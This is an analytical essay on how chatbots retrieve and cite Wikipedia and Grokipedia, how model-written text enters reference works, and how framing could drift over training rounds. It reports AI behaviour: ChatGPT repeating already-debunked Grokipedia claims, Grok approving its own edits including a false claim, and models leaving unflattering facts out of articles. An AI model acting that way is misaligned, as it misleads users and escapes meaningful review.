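The search queries a chatbot chooses can affect how it frames an answer. If a user asks what effective altruism is, a search for "effective altruism definition" would probably bring up encyclopedias and the movement's own sites, while "effective altruism criticism" would bring up magazine essays about FTX. A chatbot that runs both searches will have critics among its sources, even though the user didn't ask about them.

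Retrieval needs no retraining, so an edit can reach users within days, as soon as a search engine has fetched the new version of the article. Outdated text also reaches users through retrieval. A chatbot that opened a Grokipedia article in August 2026, during the site's freeze, got the spring version.

Chatbots answer many questions without searching the web. Lafferty summarises research by the marketing firm Profound, which found that about 18% of more than 700,000 American ChatGPT conversations from late 2025 triggered a web search. A user who asks about the rationalist community may therefore get an answer based only on what the model learned in training.

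### The January 2026 counts

The Verge gathered figures from several firms in January 2026. The largest set came from Ahrefs, which sells tools for tracking and improving websites' search visibility. Of the ChatGPT responses Ahrefs collected to 13.6 million prompts, more than 263,000 referred to Grokipedia and 2.9 million to the English Wikipedia, according to the extract in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. Those are 1.9% and 21% of responses, a ratio of about one to eleven.

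The Grokipedia citations covered roughly 95,000 different pages, an average of fewer than three responses per page. The total came from the wide range of articles cited, few of which can have appeared often.

Other assistants cited Grokipedia much less. The table uses the counts in Semana's *Tras ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot y Claude también citan información de la Grokipedia*, which also come from Ahrefs by way of The Verge.

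| Assistant | Questions asked | Answers citing Grokipedia | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13.6 million | 263,000 | 1 in 52 |
| Gemini | 9.5 million | 8,600 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 14 million | 7,700 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Google AI Overviews | 120 million | 567 | 1 in 212,000 |
| Perplexity | 14 million | 2 | 1 in 7 million |

For Anthropic's Claude there were only anecdotal reports.

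Jim Yu, who runs the analytics firm BrightEdge, told The Verge that ChatGPT often placed Grokipedia among its first sources, while AI Overviews usually listed it as a supplementary reference among several others. Both used it mostly for definitions and other encyclopedic lookups on subjects he called "non-sensitive". The question "What is longtermism?" would fit that description, but one about the Zizians might not.

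### Why the firms' figures disagree

According to Storyboard18, Profound estimated that Grokipedia received 0.01 to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations, a share that had been rising since mid-November. Ahrefs' figure of 1.9% is roughly 100 to 200 times as large.

Some of the gap comes from the denominators. Ahrefs' figure is a share of answers, and Profound's is a share of links. If an answer that cites Grokipedia links to it once, then

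> share of citations ≈ share of answers ÷ average number of citations per answer

If the average answer has ten links, 1.9% of answers equals 0.19% of citations, which is still about ten times Profound's upper figure. The average answer would need about 100 to 200 links to close the gap completely, so the two firms must also have sampled different kinds of questions.

According to Bek's *Ahrefs Brand Radar Methodology*, Ahrefs takes its questions from its database of Google search keywords and from Google's "People Also Ask" boxes, then adds related sub-questions. The sample therefore leaves out requests to draft emails or fix code. If only 18% of ordinary conversations involve a web search, Wikipedia can hardly be cited in 21% of ordinary answers. Ahrefs' percentages are better read as estimates for short factual questions, the kind a newcomer would ask about AI safety or effective altruism.

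A site's share of citations depends on which citations the total includes. Profound (2025) reports both a site's share of all citations and its share of citations to the ten sites that a platform cites most. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)* (Ong, 2025), a ranking that Ahrefs updates monthly, puts Wikipedia first for American queries with 10.1%, ahead of Reddit with 6.2%. These are shares of citations to the top 50 sites, so Wikipedia's share of all citations must be lower.

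### Later totals and Grokipedia's decline

Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, published Ahrefs' totals across several assistants in March: 24,914,778 citations for Wikipedia and 356,200 for Grokipedia.

Wikipedia's 70-to-1 lead in March can't be compared with its 11-to-1 lead in January, because the January ratio covers only ChatGPT. The March totals also include AI Overviews, which accounted for a large part of Wikipedia's citations and very rarely cited Grokipedia. Ahrefs collects about 282 million AI Overviews responses a month and only 14.5 million from ChatGPT. Its totals depend heavily on how many questions it puts to each assistant, and are a poor measure of how many people saw the links.

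Grokipedia lost visibility in both Google's results and AI answers during 2026. Its position in Google's results rose sharply into January and then fell within about a week, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026). Malte Landwehr of Peec AI, a firm that tracks visibility, found that ChatGPT, AI Mode and AI Overviews all began recommending the site less often at the same time. Stan Ventures, a search-marketing agency, cited Ahrefs estimates that Grokipedia's monthly visits from search fell from 1.16 million in February to under 210,000 in April. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) described a further decline that spring, and an update in August reported that the drops were continuing.

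This is probably because the assistants find pages through search engines. Google's *AI features and your website* requires a page to be eligible for ordinary search results before Google's AI answers can link to it. Peec AI argues that ChatGPT also uses Google Search extensively, so a site that loses its ranking there loses citations in ChatGPT too.

In *Are Citations in AI Search Affected by Google Organic Visibility Changes?*, Ray found the same pattern on 11 sites between 20 January and 16 February 2026. Their estimated search traffic fell by an average of 26.7%, their ChatGPT citations by 27.8% and their AI Mode citations by 23.8%. Their citations in Perplexity, which seems to rely mainly on other search sources, fell by only 2.9%. Data from 11 sites can't rule out a common cause, such as Google and OpenAI separately marking down the same pages, but the smaller drop in Perplexity makes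 Peec AI's explanation more plausible.

If that explanation is right, Google's ranking system strongly affects which encyclopedia's framing reaches a chatbot's users. Grokipedia's articles on the three movements could lose most of their influence through retrieval in a few weeks without changing at all.

Citations to other sites are unstable too. Profound tracked 883,000 pages across seven AI search engines and found that the median page lost half its citation share within 11 days of its peak. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported in August that Reddit's share had dropped within days. The January counts were taken when Grokipedia's citations were near their peak, so they are a poor guide to how often ChatGPT cites it now.

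### The Guardian's test of GPT-5.2

The Guardian examined individual answers, which the marketing firms' totals leave out. In January 2026 its journalists asked GPT-5.2, then the newest model behind ChatGPT, more than a dozen questions, and it cited Grokipedia nine times. The subjects included Holocaust deniers and political structures in Iran, according to The Indian Express article *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times*.

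ChatGPT didn't cite Grokipedia when the journalists prompted it to repeat falsehoods about the attack on the US Capitol or media bias against Donald Trump. Dataconomy adds HIV/AIDS. The press had already reported Grokipedia's errors on these subjects. ChatGPT did cite Grokipedia on more obscure questions, such as the Iranian government's links to the telephone company MTN-Irancell, where its answers were also more assertive. It also cited Grokipedia on the historian Richard Evans, an expert witness in the trial over David Irving's Holocaust denial, and repeated claims that the Guardian had already debunked.

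An OpenAI spokesperson replied that ChatGPT's web search "aims to draw from a broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints". The spokesperson said the company applies safety filters to links associated with severe harms and shows users which sources informed a response. The reply doesn't address slant. A filter for severe harms would let through a lopsided account of LessWrong, and readers can't tell from a list of links which page supplied the emphasis.

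Journalists chose these questions to find problems, so the nine citations can't be used to estimate a typical citation rate. The Evans example is still the most direct evidence here that Grokipedia's content reaches chatbots' answers, because few other pages are likely to make the same false claims. Framing is harder to trace to one source, since dozens of sites might mention FTX early in an account of effective altruism.

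The pattern of subjects suggests that Grokipedia would matter most for obscure topics. Effective altruism and AI safety have extensive coverage, so many other pages could appear in the search results. A little-known rationalist organisation or a minor figure in the movement may have only a few pages, and an AI-written article could easily be one of them.

### Citations and influence

A chatbot can cite Wikipedia's article on effective altruism for the year the name was coined but take its view of the movement from a magazine essay. It can also use a page without citing it. Bek mentions this when describing Ahrefs' product, which distinguishes pages an assistant found from those it cited. Ahrefs can also overcount citations, because it keeps links that a model has made up.

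Training can influence an answer even when every link in it is accurate. *Some Brands On ChatGPT's Cited Pages Still Got Few Mentions* (Southern, 2026) describes a test of ChatGPT's product comparisons. Brands that ChatGPT rarely named without search also appeared less often when it searched, even when the pages it cited covered them. This result fits a model that selects from retrieved pages partly according to what it has already learned, but it doesn't prove that training caused the omissions, because well-known brands may simply do better in both settings. In LLMpedia, two models left Roko's basilisk out of their articles on LessWrong, and they might leave it out again even if they were given Wikipedia's article.

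The firms behind these counts sell services to companies that worry about how chatbots describe them, so they benefit if citations seem important and hard to predict. That gives them no obvious reason to favour Wikipedia or Grokipedia. The samples are a more serious concern. Ahrefs uses the free versions of the chatbots, covers English best, and may miss niche questions. Bek calls the metrics "directional indicators" and says the firm claims no validated link between how often people search for something on Google and how often they ask a chatbot about it.

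None of the firms reports a separate count for questions about AI risk, effective altruism or the rationalist community, and none of the questions reported from the Guardian's test concerned them. Wikipedia's 21% is an average across topics ranging from kidney disease to shopping. Its share for AI risk and the two movements could be higher, because many questions about them ask for a definition, or lower, because the movements' own websites compete for the same searches.

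A direct test would be much cheaper than a training experiment. Researchers could save the pages that a chatbot retrieves for "What is effective altruism?" and have the model answer from them several hundred times. Half the runs would use Wikipedia's article as it stands, and the other half would use a version with the same facts but with FTX and the misconduct allegations moved from the lead to the end. If the answer's opening paragraph mentioned FTX in 60% of the first group and 35% of the second, the article's order would account for the 25-percentage-point difference, since everything else stayed the same. Repeating the test with different numbers of competing pages would show how quickly other sources weaken the effect.

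## What happens when models write the reference text

Language models also influence reference text, because people now use them to write or revise it. Chatbots retrieve some of that text, and developers train later models on it. Suppose a model slightly shifts the framing of effective altruism whenever it rewrites an article, and the next model learns from the rewritten version. The shifts could add up over several rounds, or human writing could keep offsetting them.

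### The loop

A developer trains a model on a corpus that includes Wikipedia's article on effective altruism. Someone asks the model for an article on the movement, and it writes one from its training, pages it retrieves, or both. Once the new article is online, a chatbot may retrieve it within days and repeat its framing to a user. Months later, a crawler collects the article, and another developer trains a new model on it.

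Each of these steps already happens somewhere. Gildersleve (2025), in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia's future*, points out that Grok, which writes Grokipedia, probably trained on Wikipedia. ChatGPT has cited Grokipedia. Some developers create the loop deliberately, as the makers of the German model Soofi S did when they trained it on synthetic rewrites in Wikipedia's style. But to show that a particular framing has passed through the whole loop, a researcher would have to trace one marker, such as the mention of FTX in the opening paragraph, through two models and the text between them, and rule out newspapers as its source at each stage.

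Reference text written by models often doesn't show where it came from. Some Grokipedia pages contain the words "Wait, no, can't cite Wiki", apparently left over from Grok's instructions. If Grok avoids citing Wikipedia even where it drew on it, Grokipedia's references understate how much the site relies on Wikipedia.

A shorter loop involves only xAI's products. Grokipedia sometimes cites conversations with Grok, a pattern that Triedman and Mantzarlis call "LLM auto-citogenesis". The term adapts "citogenesis", the cartoonist Randall Munroe's word for when a journalist copies an unsourced claim from Wikipedia and an editor then cites the journalist's article as the source.

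Other reference sites could also become part of the loop. Longterm Wiki's page on LessWrong cites Wikipedia's account of the rationalist community. The page would be an example of the loop only if a model drafted it, since people cite Wikipedia as well.

### A claim that returns through the press

A chatbot's claim can reach Wikipedia through a newspaper, even if the editor who adds it would never cite a chatbot. Suppose a reporter reads in a chatbot's answer that neoreaction began on LessWrong and prints this without checking, and an editor then adds it to Wikipedia, citing the story as a reputable source. If a model is later trained on both the story and the Wikipedia article, its training data contains the claim twice, with no sign that both copies came from one chatbot.

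Reporters use models too. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 186,000 articles that 1,500 American newspapers published in summer 2025. About 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local outlets. Wikipedia draws its criticism of the rationalists mainly from large magazines and newspapers, so the audit's average probably overstates the risk of AI use in the articles it cites.

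Model-written text can also enter encyclopedias through press releases. In a side test of United Nations press releases, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff found that up to 20% of those from 2024 scored at least 0.5 on an AI detector's scale, compared with 1.6% in 2022 and less than 1% in earlier years. They suspect that some of the high-scoring releases are translations.

Such counts measure who wrote the sentences, not where the claims came from. Detectors will miss a false claim that a reporter took from a chatbot and wrote up by hand, but they may flag a properly reported story if a chatbot tidied the prose. The 9% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a chatbot's claims reach print.

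Very little text is enough for this route to matter. One remark in a TechCrunch article helped establish the association between LessWrong and neoreaction in Wikipedia, years before chatbots existed. Since 16 September 2026 the English Wikipedia has had a filter for citations that may come from AI. It may catch a link that an editor copied from a chatbot, but it cannot identify a newspaper story whose reporter consulted one.

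### How much of Wikipedia models have written

An early estimate comes from Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*. They ran two detectors on 2,909 English articles that editors had created in August 2024. GPTZero is a commercial product whose method is secret. Binoculars is open, and computes

> score = log perplexity of the text ÷ log cross-perplexity

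Cross-perplexity measures how surprising one model's predictions for a text are to another model. Binoculars flags a text with a low score because the text is about as predictable as a model's own writing.

Brooks and colleagues tuned both tools to flag no more than 1% of articles from before March 2022, when few people used models to write. GPTZero then flagged 156 of the new articles, or 5.36%, and Binoculars flagged 96. Subtracting the 1% of expected false alarms from GPTZero's figure gives their estimate of 4.36%. They also report that the tools flagged 39 and 31 of the 2,965 old articles. The larger count is 1.3% of the old articles, so an estimate nearer 4% may be safer.

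They call this a lower bound because they did not know how many model-written articles the tools missed. The general correction is

> true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If GPTZero caught only half of the model-written articles, the true share would be about 8.9% (0.0436 ÷ 0.49). If it caught nearly all of them, the share would stay close to 4.4%.

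The flags do seem to detect AI writing. The two tools jointly flagged 45 of the new articles and none of the old ones. Brooks and colleagues read the 45 and found eight that promoted a business or organisation and eight that pushed a viewpoint, often on a polarising political topic. One user changed the result of an Albanian conflict from "Mixed Results" to "Victory", and within an hour created an AI-written page on a related uprising. Wikipedia's moderators later deleted the page and banned the user.

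In that case, the slant came from the person, and the model supplied fluent prose. An admirer or an enemy of the rationalists could use a model the same way, so the share of model-written text is weak evidence of which way its framing leans.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, looked for traces of models in the vocabulary of whole subject areas. They had GPT-4o mini revise some of Wikipedia's best articles and noted which words became more or less common. Then they checked whether the same words had changed in Wikipedia itself. For a single word, their method amounts to

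> estimated influence = (observed frequency − expected frequency) ÷ (expected frequency × *r*)

where *r* is the proportional change that a model's revision causes. If revision doubles the use of a word, *r* is 1, and a word that appears 1% more often than expected implies an influence of 1%.

Huang and colleagues combined the frequencies of many words, subtracted the trend from before 2023, and estimated the influence of language models at about 1% in some categories by January 2025. Their categories included philosophy and computer science, the closest to effective altruism and AI safety. The method has no error rate for individual articles, and the result depends on which words are included. It could also count text by a person who picked up "crucial" from reading chatbots' answers. Their estimate is lower than Brooks and colleagues' largely because it covers old articles as well as new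 ones.

More recent figures rely on Pangram, a commercial detector. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university classes write for Wikipedia, reports in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* that Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that the share of students' text flagged by Pangram peaked in spring 2025, then fell to just above 10% after staff began warning participants. Most of the flagged text was in drafts and exercises that Wikipedia readers never see.

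The latest estimate for Wikipedia as a whole comes from Ilyas Lebleu, a volunteer who helped found a project to remove AI-written text. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* reports that Pangram flagged about 20% of new articles and drafts in late 2025 and 15 or 16% in early 2026.

| Source | Text tested | Method | Errors | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks and colleagues | New articles, August 2024 | GPTZero and Binoculars | About 1% false alarms, misses unknown | At least 4.36% |
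| Huang and colleagues | Articles in eight categories, to January 2025 | Word frequencies | Varies with the words chosen | About 1% in some categories |
| Wiki Education | New articles from its programmes since 2022 | Pangram | Misses unknown | 5.8% |
| Wiki Education | Students' text after the warnings began | Pangram | Misses unknown | Just above 10% |
| Lebleu, in IBTimes UK | New articles and drafts, early 2026 | Pangram | No false alarms on old text, misses unknown | 15 to 16% |

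The table doesn't establish growth from 4% to 16%, because Lebleu's figure includes drafts, many of which reviewers reject, and the detectors differ. Lebleu suggests that the recent fall could mean the new rules are working or that models are improving faster than detectors.

Evidence from another field makes the second explanation plausible. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) describes a test in which Pangram classified 400 AI-rewritten abstracts from each of several models, along with 5,000 calibration abstracts. Pangram raised few false alarms, but the share of rewritten abstracts it missed varied widely between model versions. If it behaves the same way on encyclopedia articles, the share of articles it flags could fall just because editors switched to a newer chatbot.

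Wikipedia still seems to contain less model-written text than the rest of the web. From a sample of 5.1 million pages, Visokay and colleagues estimated that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for false alarms and misses. The figure was 11.6% among the few hundred most heavily linked domains, which include Wikimedia, and 27.5% among the least connected domains, mostly small businesses and personal sites. Because a page counts even if a model only edited it, these figures don't measure how much of the web's text models wrote.

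The Pew Research Center got a lower number from a similar archive. ChannelNews' *One In Three New Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Writing* reports that 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's launch, the share was 35%. Pew reports the share that one detector flagged, without correcting for AI-written pages it missed, which probably explains part of the gap. Pew also compared two versions of the detector, which agreed on 96% of pages. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because two detectors will agree on most pages whenever most pages are plainly human-written.

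None of this measures changes to long-standing articles such as the ones on effective altruism and LessWrong. Most of the flagged submissions come from new editors, according to Lebleu. Many experienced editors watch articles on contested subjects and would probably revert a wholesale AI rewrite. A single reworded sentence would be harder to spot, and most detectors need more text than that.

### Wikipedia's rules on model-written text

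In August 2025, the English Wikipedia's editors made it easier to quickly delete suspected AI-written articles. On 24 November, they adopted a guideline against using language models "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The guideline did not cover existing articles.

On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia editors accepted a much broader ban (404 Media, *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*). The ban prohibits using models to generate or rewrite article content anywhere on the site. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and the great majority supported the change (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

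The ban has two exceptions, which Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes. Editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing or to translate an article from another language edition. Both leave some room for framing to change. According to the rule, a model asked for copyedits can alter the meaning of a text. An editor checking grammar may let through a one-word change from "argues" to "claims" in an account of Yudkowsky's views. Translation can carry one edition's selection of facts into another, even when every sentence is faithful.

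Other editions have followed. KultureGeek's *Wikipédia en français interdit désormais l'IA générative pour rédiger des articles* reports that 92% of 113 participants on the French Wikipedia voted for a ban in a poll that closed in mid-September 2026. Experienced contributors there may still use a model to summarise a source they have read. The Ukrainian edition has also banned AI-written articles, with exceptions for proofreading and for translation by editors fluent in both languages, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian Wikipedia has banned the creation and editing of articles using AI*.

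Software helps enforce the rules. In late September 2026 the English Wikipedia began warning editors who paste text from a chatbot, and other editions got the feature in October. According to Wikimedia Diff's *Tech News 2026* (2026), the software recognises text from five chatbots by markers in the copied HTML, the code behind a web page's formatting, and tags the edit for review. Editors who retype the text or strip its formatting before pasting will avoid the warning.

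Editors wrote these rules mainly because models make false or unverifiable claims. According to Wiki Education, chatbots often cite sources that don't contain the claim. When Pangram flags a student's text, staff remove it from live articles and ask the student to find each claim in its source. If the student can, the text may return.

That is a sensible way to catch errors, but it isn't designed to catch slanted framing. A model-written paragraph about effective altruism could mention FTX first and the donations last, cite a source for every statement, and still pass. Wikipedia's editors would then have to deal with it through their ordinary disputes over neutrality, as they do with slanted paragraphs that people write.

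### Grok as Grokipedia's editor

Grokipedia has no such ban, since a model writes the whole site. People can contribute only by suggesting changes. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026), a pseudonymous Wikipedia editor who had submitted over 100 suggestions to Grokipedia says that contributors propose a change, cite sources and try to persuade the AI.

Within a few months of the launch, Grok was proposing most of the edits as well as reviewing them. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University analysed the site's edits, and CJR published the results in February 2026 as *Grok Is Now Editing Itself*. Grok's suggestions jumped in December 2025, overtook those from people, and grew to more than three quarters of the total. Grok accepted about two thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

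The similar rates don't show whether Grok favours its own proposals, because its proposals and people's proposals were about different things. Equal treatment could have produced a wider gap or a narrower one. Grok did sometimes reject its own proposals for sensible reasons. For example, it proposed updating Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's article to include her dispute with a Fox News host, then rejected the addition as too minor.

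A model is worst at reviewing its own text where it has the facts wrong. On 31 January 2026, Grok proposed adding to the article on Musk that he had never been mentioned in the Epstein files. A batch of files released the day before mentioned him several times. A reader with different information might have caught this at once, but a second pass by Grok starts from much the same knowledge and habits.

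DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, give a lower figure for Grok's share. Two Grok accounts made 57.8% of the 225,496 proposals in their sample, which covered 34,519 pages. The Tow Center's analysis stopped in January, when Grok was most active, while DiResta and Robertson's sample runs into the summer, after Grok had stopped making proposals but people had not. Just 13 users made 42.6% of the human proposals.

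They also found that the public log had become unreliable. After the March 2026 rewrite, it listed many accepted changes as rejected, although some of their content was still in the articles. Nine of ten early changes to the article on the actress Prunella Scales had this problem. A researcher tracing how Grokipedia's account of the rationalists changed would need dated copies of the article, not just the log.

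Grok's proposals seem to draw on daily news and trending topics on X, so the loop keeps taking in new human writing as well as text from Wikipedia and Grokipedia itself. But a model chooses what to read, and the writing reaches it through a social network with its own biases. An article on effective altruism could change quickly after a scandal that trended on X, but hardly change after a careful book was published.

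### Model collapse

Researchers have mostly studied the loop as a threat to model quality. In the best-known demonstration, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on text the first one generated, and repeated the process. The text got worse with each round. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every round.

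Rare things disappear first. Suppose a fraction *p* of a model's texts contains some detail, and the next model trains on a sample of *n* of them. The chance that the sample lacks the detail altogether is

> chance of loss = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 2% of a model's accounts of LessWrong gave the survey figure on neoreactionaries, a sample of 100 accounts would have a 13% chance of leaving it out. If the sample omits the figure, no later model can recover it from that text. Over many rounds, uncommon details give way to common ones, and the accounts become more alike.

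*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, argues that this setup is unrealistic because Shumailov and colleagues mostly discarded the old data in each round, whereas the web keeps old pages alongside new ones. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues let human and synthetic text accumulate, their models did not collapse. In a simple mathematical case, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replace the old, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times its first value if the data accumulate.

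The later theoretical paper *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, is less reassuring. It argues that even a small fixed fraction of synthetic data can eventually stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means, since a model can stop improving without its output degenerating as the jackrabbit model's did. The proofs also do not describe what developers do in practice, because developers choose their synthetic text, and some of it helps, as the questions written from Wikipedia passages helped Olmo 3.

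The accumulation argument is mostly convincing for Wikipedia. Wikipedia's old versions are still available, and the Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 on a copy from March 2023, before AI-written articles were common. But a model can't learn about the Zizians from that copy, and AI may have written some of the later text that covers them.

### How framing could drift

Loss of variety and drift of framing are different problems. In the sampling example, a detail found in 2% of accounts will on average appear in 2% of the next round's accounts, though chance may remove it. A model with a steady slant, by contrast, shifts the average framing in one direction, and it could do so while its prose stays varied and accurate.

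Model-written reference text can make an account both less varied and more favourable. Two models wrote about LessWrong for LLMpedia without mentioning Roko's basilisk or neoreaction. If later models learned about the site mainly from articles like those, they would learn little about these scandals.

A small calculation shows when a steady slant would matter. Put the human framing of effective altruism at 0 on a scale where 1 is the distance between the two invented sentences about FTX, one of which opens with the giving and the other with Bankman-Fried. Let *a* be the share of reference text that models write, and *b* the slant that a model adds to the framing it learned. After each round,

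> new framing = *a* × (old framing + *b*) + (1 − *a*) × 0

The framing stops moving when the new value equals the old one, which gives

> settled framing = *ab* ÷ (1 − *a*)

The table uses an invented slant of 0.1, a tenth of the distance between the two sentences.

| Share written by models (*a*) | Settled framing of all reference text | Framing of the model-written part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
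| 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

When models write 5% of the reference text, roughly the share that Brooks and colleagues found among new articles, the loop adds almost nothing to the model's own slant of 0.1. At 80%, the model-written text ends up five times as far from the human framing as that slant alone would move it. If models wrote everything, the framing would shift by another 0.1 each round and never settle.

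The formula assumes that a model learns its framing only from reference text, but real models also learn from newspapers, forums and books. If only a tenth of the framing came from reference text and the rest stayed at 0, the settled value at 80% would fall from 0.4 to about 0.09.

It also assumes that every model adds the same slant. Models from different companies may have opposite slants that partly cancel out, and the people who prompt them have slants of their own. Grok's biographies of American politicians exaggerate differences already present in Wikipedia's text, which suggests another pattern. If each model doubled the slant it learned, the slant would grow without limit once models wrote more than half of the text. But one comparison of two encyclopedias can't show that the exaggeration would continue from round to round.

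Keeping the old human text, the remedy for collapse, only slows this kind of drift. Suppose a corpus starts with one unit of human text and each new model adds one unit of its own, while people add nothing. After *n* additions, the average framing is

> *b* × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*n* + 1))

With a slant of 0.1, the framing shifts by 0.20 after ten rounds and 0.30 after thirty, compared with 1.0 and 3.0 if each round's text replaced the last. The total shift grows more and more slowly but has no upper limit. The framing eventually stops shifting only if there is a steady supply of new human writing.

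That writing has to be independent, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. Journalists and editors read Wikipedia and ask chatbots questions, so their own framing may follow the text that already exists. If people take a share *h* of their framing from it, the settled value becomes

> *ab* ÷ ((1 − *a*)(1 − *h*))

If models write 5% of the text and *h* is 0.9, the framing settles at about 0.05, ten times as far out as before. A reporter lowers *h* by spending a week interviewing rationalists and raises it by asking a chatbot for background, even if the reporter writes every sentence of the story.
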